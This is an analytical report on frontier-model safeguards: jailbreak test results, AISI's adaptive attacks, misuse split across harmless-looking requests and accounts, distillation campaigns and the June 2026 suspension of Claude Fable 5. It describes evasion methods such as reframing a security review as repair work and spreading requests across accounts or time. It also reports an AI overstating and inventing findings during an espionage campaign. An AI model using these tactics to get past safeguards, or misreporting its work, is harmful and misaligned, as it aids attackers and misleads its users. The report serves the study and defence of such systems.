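Expert attacks succeeded far more often than random ones. About 6 per cent of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, against 77 per cent of the expert ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from about 2 per cent to 46 per cent. However, the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random search. In domains where random attacks did well against these two models, expert attacks nearly always did well too. A developer could therefore find many of its models' weak points with a simple automated search before skilled attackers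 arrive.

A newer model was not necessarily safer. Ten of the expert combinations were universal jailbreaks for biological requests on the older Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. But in the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had a similar or greater number of universal jailbreaks than Grok 4.3.

The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. They also measure the cost of finding a jailbreak, which can be much higher than the cost of using one. If somebody spent $14,000 finding a jailbreak and shared it with 1,000 people, the search would have cost $14 per user. A high search cost therefore deters isolated attackers more than groups, unless the developer blocks the jailbreak before it spreads.

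Making one model hard to break may also achieve little if an attacker can use another. FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that someone refused by a well-defended model will probably try several others. If Grok 4.5, which is easier to break, can help with a given attack almost as well as Claude Fable 5 can, Anthropic's safeguards protect Anthropic's reputation more than they protect potential victims. If only Claude Fable 5 is capable enough, its safeguards are the ones that matter.

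### What it means that a model held

Claude Fable 5, which FAR.AI tested after the model's suspension in June, and GPT-5.6 Sol "held" in that none of the 1,500 combinations met the 75 per cent threshold in any domain. By the rule of three, zero successes among 1,000 random combinations is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.3 per cent. If the sample was representative of the 100 million possible combinations, as many as 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound on what a random search would probably cost if any universal jailbreaks exist, and the true cost could be far higher.

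The threshold also excludes jailbreaks that might be very useful to a criminal, such as one that worked on two thirds of the cyber requests. The automated graders missed 23.6 per cent of the successes that human reviewers had identified in a validation sample, and 33 per cent in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, a biological jailbreak that worked every time would score only 67 per cent and would not count as universal. They are probably not spread evenly, since the graders did recognise the ten biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. But false alarms were rarer than misses, at 2.3 per cent, so the counts are still more likely to be too low than too high. Timm and colleagues argue that these errors do not change the ranking of the models, which is plausible given how large the differences between them are.

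The researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate or would give an attacker much more than other tools do, so some of the successful attacks may have been useless in practice. They also tested only direct chat through the companies' programming interfaces, not long tasks in which the models use tools.

The most important limitation is that every attack was static. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust to a model's replies because running them on so many combinations and requests would have been too expensive. They acknowledge that these methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. A model that passed therefore resisted many known techniques, but the test did not measure how it would respond to an attacker who adapted to its replies.

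### GPT-5.6 Sol under adaptive attack

AISI had already tested GPT-5.6 Sol this way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, describes several rounds in which AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the safeguards. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable.

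FAR.AI tested the same model in the week of 13 July and found no universal jailbreak in any domain. This is compatible with AISI's result, because OpenAI had worked to block the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported before the launch, and FAR.AI did not adapt its attacks to the model. But AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks, so FAR.AI's failure to find one with static attacks a few days later is weak evidence that the underlying weakness was gone.

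OpenAI points out that AISI had help that ordinary attackers lack. AISI could read the reasoning of the AI monitor that judges whether a reply is dangerous, and the exact wording of the policy that the monitor applies. It also saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI gave similar access to the four private red-teaming organisations that tested the model for more than a month, and reports that before launch it fixed every problem they found.

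Because of this extra access, "within hours" is not a good estimate of how long a member of the public would need. An outsider learns only that a request was blocked and has to guess why. OpenAI may also restrict or ban the account after repeated attempts, which would slow the search further. Even so, the extra access affects how long the search takes more than whether there is a weakness to find. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, developers should not rely for long on outsiders not knowing how the defences work. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers details of the defences for the same reason.

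OpenAI got a more encouraging result from its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips, a common type of AI processor. It tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the blocking systems off, the model succeeded 83.0 per cent of the time with the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. The jailbroken model's success rate fell to 10.0 per cent with the initial safeguards on, and to zero after OpenAI made further changes.

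The fall from 83 to 10 per cent shows how much the outer safeguards contributed even before anyone had adapted them to this attack. Long tasks give the safeguards more opportunities to block an attack, and an attack on CyberGym had to get past them across hundreds of interactions with tools. If each of 300 interactions has an independent 99 per cent chance of going unblocked, the attack has only about a 5 per cent chance of getting through the whole task.

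But the chances may not be independent. A jailbreak that makes a monitor misclassify one step may make it misclassify the next 299 in the same way, and AISI's jailbreaks did keep working through long tasks. The final figure of zero also shows only that the repair worked against one attack OpenAI had already seen, which is easier than stopping new attacks.

OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model, and aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort. It says the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. It acknowledges that this can get in the way of legitimate requests, which users can retry on a less capable model. Part of the increase in resistance may therefore come from blocking more broadly rather than from better distinguishing attackers from other users.

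### Whether jailbreaks have become more expensive

Several groups that test safeguards agree that the best ones have become harder to break. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) drew on two years of testing. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI found some way to bypass the safeguards of every system it had tested, but its red-teamers needed longer to find a universal jailbreak, which AISI considered a major advance. It also found that protection varied widely between systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly concludes that developers have made safeguards much harder to get past, but that people and algorithms can still do so consistently.

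Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results on their leaderboard to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic published its Constitutional Classifiers, the kind described earlier, in February 2025, deployed them with Claude Opus 4 that May, and described a more efficient version in 2026. OpenAI introduced its own layered safeguards with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. Both companies' previous flagship models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks.

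However, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI had found a universal jailbreak that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious cyber requests. As with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI may have changed the safeguards before FAR.AI's test. But two successive OpenAI models have resisted a wide range of known techniques and failed against specialists who could adapt, so it is hard to dismiss either case as an accident.

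Attackers may also face the extra effort for only a short time. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems without access to the model's inner workings. Attackers can then replace some of the expert hours these systems had taken to break with computing time, which is much easier to buy. The technique still requires an expensive search against the live model, and the developer may notice the large number of suspicious requests from the same accounts.

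Test results need to include how long the attacker kept trying, because safeguards can weaken under sustained pressure. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 AI safety benchmarks, found this for safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, according to an iAfrica article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting. The article gives no figures for how quickly the safeguards weaken, so it is better evidence that they weaken than of how much.

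The tracker's results for prompt injection show why the limit on attempts matters. Attackers compromised the best performer, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, within 15 attempts 2.3 per cent of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, about one in 650 would succeed, and an attacker who made 1,000 would have about a 79 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure could be lower, because some scenarios may resist every attack of that kind, or higher, because attackers who make 1,000 attempts learn from the first 15.

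## What happens when misuse is split across harmless-looking requests and many accounts?

Jailbreak tests measure whether a model will answer a request it should refuse. In misuse by decomposition, an attacker splits a project into innocent-looking pieces, like the user with forty accounts in the earlier example, and never has to make such a request.

Each harmless-looking request is still weak evidence of misuse. Suppose a harmful project has 20 steps, and many honest people need help with each of them. One user in 100,000 is an attacker working on the project, and an attacker is twice as likely as an honest user to ask for help with any given step. After one request, the chance that the user is an attacker is about 1 in 50,000, so blocking it would make little sense. Each further request doubles the odds, if the requests are independent evidence. After all 20, the odds are about ten to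 one that the user is an attacker.

A classifier that judges each request separately never puts the chance of misuse above 1 in 50,000. Judging a whole conversation helps only if the attacker makes every request in it. If the attacker divides the steps equally among four accounts, the estimated chance for each account reaches only about 1 in 3,000. Spacing out the requests works just as well, because if the attacker makes one a week and the developer deletes its records after 30 days, the records never contain more than five of them.

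The calculation is also too optimistic because real requests are rarely independent. In computer security, professionals and criminals may make the same requests, so a developer who sees all 20 can tell what the user is doing but not whether the user has permission to do it.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that exploited this ambiguity. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

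The operators built their own framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They chose a target, and the framework used Claude to divide the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, which other instances of Claude then carried out. The operators also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. They probably needed this cover story because the instance that divided up the work had more information about the attack than the others.

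Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. At its busiest, the operation sent several requests per second, far more than people could type. People mainly approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in or choosing which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work.

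The 80 to 90 per cent figure measures Claude's share of the effort and is little guide to how well the work went. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

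The attack's sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier and to investigate large-scale distributed operations. Anthropic did not publish the operation's start date, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the group had been using Claude before anyone noticed.

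Outsiders have little else to check the account against. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical indicators, such as internet addresses or file signatures, that other security teams could look for in their own records. It based its estimate of Claude's share on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but did not publish the calculation. The company also sells AI for cyber defence, which the report recommends, so it has an interest in readers taking the threat seriously.

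A later case is easier to check. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that used AI throughout its operations. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. Anthropic named the malware and gave technical indicators, and two months earlier Microsoft had described how the group stole data through hotel wifi. This makes it more credible that spies use AI to run intrusions, but it does not confirm the figures for GTG-1002.

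### The same method in extortion and weapons work

Anthropic presents GTG-1002 as an escalation from a data-extortion case it reported in August 2025. In the earlier case, the attacker got into organisations through compromised VPNs, the private connections that staff use to reach an internal network. That operation was smaller and people still directed it, whereas GTG-1002's operators mostly supervised.

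Within a year, extortionists were delegating much more to AI. In its 2026 report, Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. AI agents did nearly all the work for one affiliate, which broke into a software supplier and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. It also copied login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

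Anthropic says that GTG-1002's method has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and that anyone can download software that reproduces much of it. The company chose these cases because they were notable, so they are poor evidence of how common such attacks are. But they suggest that an attacker no longer needs a state's resources to divide a project among many instances of a model.

According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026), Anthropic found that a unit in northern Yemen had split weapons work across separate Claude conversations so that no single prompt revealed the whole plan. The unit used Claude in place of software engineers on three weapons programmes, including a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Anthropic's safeguards blocked some of the requests and missed others. The unit test-fired a guided rocket,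 apparently without success, and Anthropic found no evidence that it had produced a working weapon.

### Operations that use several developers' models

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that a meaningful share of the threat activity it saw fell into a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating text or modifying code, that could be innocent or abusive. After ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's direct requests for malicious code, the developer asked for components that were not harmful in themselves and probably assembled them into malware elsewhere. In a group of Korean-language accounts, each account focused on a particular task.

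OpenAI can link accounts on its own service, but it cannot see what their owners do on other services. It reported that attackers increasingly appeared to use several companies' models. The Russian operation Stop News used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators. Chinese-language users who got help from ChatGPT with phishing (deceptive messages meant to steal passwords or deliver malware) also asked how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI could not confirm whether they did.

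In another case, Anthropic exposed an influence operation in 2025, and OpenAI linked it to a group whose accounts OpenAI had disrupted the year before. OpenAI made the link only because Anthropic had published its findings. If neither company had published, each would probably have treated the group as a separate, smaller problem.

Developers can share such findings privately and sooner. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists an information-sharing agreement announced in March 2025 and a May 2026 brief on sharing information about frontier AI risks. But the information reaches only the companies that take part, and an attacker can still move one stage of the work to a model outside the group.

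### Copying a model through false accounts

Misuse split across many requests is hardest to recognise when every answer is harmless. This can happen with distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic prohibits competitors from copying Claude this way and does not sell access to Claude in China.

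Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One typical request asked only for a careful, well-explained analysis of data. Anthropic considered such requests suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability.

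Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic also accused Alibaba in June of that year. In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies. The table gives Anthropic's figures, and those for September come from reports by unwire.hk and ThePrint.

| Accused company | When Anthropic reported it | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | More than 150,000 | Not given |
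| Moonshot AI | February | More than 3.4 million | Not given |
| MiniMax | February | More than 13 million | Not given |
| Alibaba | June | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| Alibaba | September | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | September | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | September | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | September | More than 3.4 million | June and July |
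| Xiaomi | September | More than 400,000 | March and April |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so adding them could count some exchanges twice. In June, Anthropic attributed Alibaba's exchanges to more than 25,000 accounts. If the accounts shared the work equally, each made about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy programmer could easily do. A per-account limit low enough to catch most of them would therefore also have caught ordinary customers. According to Anthropic, Z.ai used only 273 accounts, averaging more than 12,000 exchanges each, so a limit might have worked better there.

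Anthropic instead looked for connections between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, showed identical patterns of use and coordinated their timing. But resellers made such connections harder to find. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

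WDEZ reports Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot and DeepSeek later passed live conversations with their own customers to Claude and used its replies as training data. This would make the misuse harder to detect than before, because ordinary people wrote the requests. Alibaba's alleged method was easier to recognise because every request included the same instruction for Claude to write out its reasoning.

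None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published its account. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI supported the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies, which they said had spread their activity over several providers to avoid detection at any one of them. Shepard (2026) reported in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* that none of the six immediately responded to a request for comment.

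China's foreign ministry did reply, urging the US not to make "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributing China's progress to its own technological strength, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. Neither side is neutral, since the two governments are competing over AI and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. Anthropic's figures are counts from its own records and do not measure how much the copying improved anyone's model.

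People disagree about whether distillation belongs with other kinds of misuse. Anthropic argues that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so copying can spread dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum treated distillation as an industry-wide concern in its brief *Adversarial Distillation*, dated the same day as Anthropic's first accusation. Critics see Anthropic's objection as a commercial complaint. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* points out that Anthropic trained its own models on copyrighted work and agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated books.

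### Whether restricted access holds

The false accounts bypassed a location restriction on customers. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview much more tightly, offering it only to selected partners in April 2026 because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that members of a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the claim. Anthropic first said only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. A week later, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a California state bulletin from Cal-CSIC, reported that Anthropic said it had revoked the unauthorised access, which in effect confirmed that outsiders had got in.

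One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The group used information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from the AI training company Mercor, to guess where to find the model. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic told reporters it had no evidence of effects beyond the vendor's systems, according to The Next Web.

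No partner had to misuse the model for the restriction to fail. Checking an organisation's legitimacy and security record does not cover every contractor with access to its systems, or every outsider a contractor might help. The group also kept its access for days without causing harm that would have drawn attention, and the first public sign came from a journalist.

Restrictions may still have kept most attackers away from Claude Fable and Mythos-class models. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that, apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse it had disrupted since December involved these models. The finding covers only misuse that Anthropic detected, and it does not separate the effect of limited access from that of the models' stronger safeguards.

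### Judging accounts instead of messages

If the evidence is spread over many requests, developers have to collect it before they can act on it. OpenAI says it looks for patterns in attackers' behaviour instead of judging isolated interactions. In the 20-step example, this means linking the four accounts and assessing their evidence together.

Shared payment methods, shared network addresses or similar timing can link accounts to each other. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other warning signs from the US agencies, such as accounts that run nonstop or new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum use. These signs help against distillation because it requires many answers, but they would be much less useful against someone who needs only 20.

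Developers have to keep records longer to detect misuse that is spread out over time. Anthropic keeps data on the use of Claude Fable 5 for 30 days, which would be enough to connect the requests in a fast campaign but not those of an attacker who makes one request a week. A developer could keep records for a year, but it would then be storing a year of everyone's conversations to find a few attackers, and a thief who got into the records could read all of those conversations.

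Identity checks make it harder for one person to open many accounts. After the February campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to open fraudulent accounts. Checks can also help a developer tell a professional from a criminal who makes the same requests, which is the purpose of trusted-access programmes. But they do not help when an attacker takes over a genuine customer's account. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, attackers stole an API key (a code that identifies a customer's software to the developer) and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

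Even when a developer identifies the right person, it may be too late to stop the misuse. unwire.hk describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic believes the consultant had links to the country's state security service. The platform runs on local models, so blocking the account did not affect it.

Everyone whose activity the developer examines loses some privacy. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* reports that OpenAI monitors activity with both automated systems and human reviewers. Anthropic traced some of the accounts in the February case to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. PC Gamer relays one reader's comment that this sounds like Anthropic admitting it can identify its users fairly easily. The same methods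 would work on a journalist or dissident with good reasons to stay anonymous.

A developer's records can also include people who have never used its product. Some of the customer conversations that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed on to Anthropic contained sensitive information, including working login details for a body linked to Russia's defence ministry. Those customers presumably did not know that Anthropic would receive what they typed.

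Wrongful bans are the other main drawback, and even a low error rate can produce many of them. Suppose 1,000 of a developer's ten million accounts belong to attackers. A system that catches 99 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else would catch 990 attackers and flag about 10,000 innocent users. Human review could clear most of those users, but only if staff read more private conversations. In its February report, Anthropic did not say how many accounts it had banned by mistake.

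Innocent users who resemble attackers by at least one of the usual signs would be more likely to be wrongly flagged. For example, a company's automated software may run all night, a university may pay for hundreds of accounts with one card, and security researchers ask about attacks as part of their job.

The US agencies also suggest that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, or move these users to a less capable model without telling them. This could make copying less worthwhile without revealing that the developer has noticed. But an honest customer under suspicion would also get worse answers. A banned user knows about the ban and can complain, while this customer would have no reason to suspect that the developer had caused the problem and no decision to appeal.

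## What did the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 show?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied. Claude Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and was available only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Three days later, after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, the US government restricted access to both versions and Anthropic suspended them for everyone.

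Anthropic had predicted at launch that people would find jailbreaks, so whether its threat model was wrong depends on what users gained from the jailbreak and whether Anthropic had considered who else might react to it.

### What Anthropic assumed at launch

In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it aimed to make universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on 12 June, Anthropic specified that jailbreaks should be either narrow or very expensive to produce, and that monitoring should catch successful attacks quickly. The plan therefore allowed for cheap jailbreaks as long as they unlocked little.

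Fable 5's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When one flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered instead and the user received a notice. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. In the model's system card (a technical report on its abilities and risks), Anthropic reported that Fable 5 with the fallback was about as capable as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, while Mythos 5 did far better on tests such as exploit development.

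Anthropic was initially less open about another limit. Users who asked for help developing frontier language models would get weaker answers without being told. US agencies later suggested similar treatment for suspected distillers. According to *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, published by Understanding AI, the company agreed after an intense backlash to move these users to Opus 4.8 openly. Understanding AI still judged Fable 5's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

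Tests before the launch gave Anthropic some reason for confidence. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find, drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two jailbreaks for specific tasks but no universal one, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that had 400 turns and could go back whenever a classifier blocked it. It succeeded 5.4 per cent of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6 per cent against Opus 4.8, though most of the tasks were simple. But AISI had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test, so experts could probably do more than the bounty hunters had.

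Monitoring required records, so Anthropic applied its 30-day retention rule to all traffic on Mythos-class models, including traffic from business customers and from people who used the models through other companies' cloud services. It said it would use the data only for safety purposes and log every time staff looked at it. Anthropic acknowledged that the policy hurt its relations with customers, and later offered some of them an alternative. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, announced a scheme that would let eligible customers keep their data in a cloud environment they control.

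### Four kinds of cyber use

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cyber classifiers should and should not block. Many entries are "dual use", meaning both attackers and defenders need them.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
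| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Fixing simple or known vulnerabilities, debugging, analysing logs | Allow, and treat most blocks as false positives |

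For vulnerability finding, the line between high and low risk depends on what other models can do, so it moves whenever a competitor releases a better one. The line is also hard to apply, because a request to look for flaws in a program may be worded the same whether the flaws are obvious or only a top expert could find them. A classifier given only the request therefore cannot determine whether the answer will be high or low risk.

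Anthropic responded to this uncertainty by giving Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier model had. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 security requests are harmful. With a small margin, a classifier might block 95 of them along with 300 harmless requests. With a large margin, it might block 99 along with 1,500 harmless requests. The larger margin would therefore block four more harmful requests and 1,200 more harmless ones.

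A large margin can also make a jailbreak less serious. Someone who gets a request past the classifier may receive only an answer from inside the margin, which Anthropic would have been willing to give had it been sure the request was safe. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak because it does not unblock any clearly dangerous behaviour.

### From release to return

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
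| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 10 June | A well-known jailbreaker claims to have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 11 June | Amazon takes its researchers' findings to US officials |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | The department lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
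| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

A person known online as Pliny the Liberator made the public claim in a post that *Fable 5 Pwned* dates to 10 June. Pliny published screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Fable 5 had not produced some of these answers and that the rest contained only general, public information. It added that coaxing the model past its own refusals does not disable the classifiers, which run separately. This explanation fits the layered design described earlier, but it comes from the company whose product was attacked.

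Amazon's findings had much greater consequences. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies called them that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

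Anthropic received the formal directive at 5:21 p.m. In it, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it had to shut out Americans as well, and users lost access at about 10 p.m.

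The partial return was easier to manage because the government named the organisations that could use Mythos 5. Lutnick's letter of 26 June also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

### What the Amazon researchers obtained

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, gave the most detailed independent account of Amazon's report. Anthropic asked her to review the report, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. She has said that Anthropic is not paying her, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes.

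Moussouris explains in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities, and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. More worryingly, Anthropic reports that the model in one case produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability.

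Anthropic gave the same problems to weaker models and reported that many of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models and permitted only routine defensive work.

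These are Anthropic's own tests, but other experts supported the general point. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that about 100 security professionals had signed an open letter from Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. They wrote that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that several other models could do similar code reviews. But Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that the other signatories had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is evidence about AI models in general rather than about this jailbreak.

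Calling the work routine and defensive also leaves out the exploit demonstration. Anthropic later listed exploit development as high-risk dual use, and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The demonstration gave an attacker nothing that a weaker model could not have provided, but it still looks like the kind of output Fable 5's classifiers should have stopped.

The replication is also limited by the researchers' use of known or planted flaws, which are good for checking whether a model complies but poor for measuring the most it could do. Anthropic showed that weaker models could match the report's results, but this leaves open whether the same approach would have worked on the difficult vulnerabilities that only a Mythos-class model can find. Testing that would require code with flaws that the weaker models cannot find.

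### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may reveal some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic did not publish the number of trials or say how much the technique varied across the trials, so the figure is of little use for predicting how the classifier would perform against someone who adapted to it.

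Moussouris had argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders, because finding a flaw is part of repairing it. Anthropic blocked the technique with a new classifier, but this had the kind of drawback she had predicted. The classifier flags more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging, which Anthropic's own list treats as benign. Anthropic did not say how many more. In September, it reported that Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but that comparison does not show how many the June classifier had added.

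The security benefit may also be small. When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 handles it, and Anthropic says that model could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. The user may therefore still get much the same help with flaws as simple as those in Amazon's report. The classifier would do more good if the technique also worked on harder flaws, but the published evidence does not show whether it does.

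Amazon's statement is consistent with that concern. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, AWS's chief information security officer, Amy Herzog, wrote that the most important purpose of the guardrails was to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research". She said that Amazon's red team had worked with Anthropic to improve Fable 5's protections and that the latest version did not give adversaries significant new abilities, but she did not say whether the earlier version had.

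Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, also tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The quoted words are Anthropic's, and the company did not say whether CAISI had checked the 99 per cent figure. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, says officials reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations. Outsiders may therefore find it hard to learn more.

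### Whether the threat model held

Anthropic's threat model held, judging by what the jailbreak is known to have produced. The company had expected low-effort jailbreaks with little effect, and this appears to have been one. The bug-bounty firm 0DIN also found Fable 5 considerably harder to jailbreak than its predecessors. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (0DIN, 2026) reports 130 working jailbreaks for Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The suspension cut 0DIN's tests short, so 11 is a minimum. FAR.AI's later failure to find a universal jailbreak is weaker evidence about the launch version, because Anthropic had added the new classifier by then.

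Critics put more weight on how quickly the safeguards failed. The security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". The Center for AI Safety noted that Anthropic had considered the version without safeguards too dangerous for public release. It argued that if people can easily jailbreak the safeguards, Fable 5 could pose the kind of foreseeable security risk that would lead governments to intervene in other technologies.

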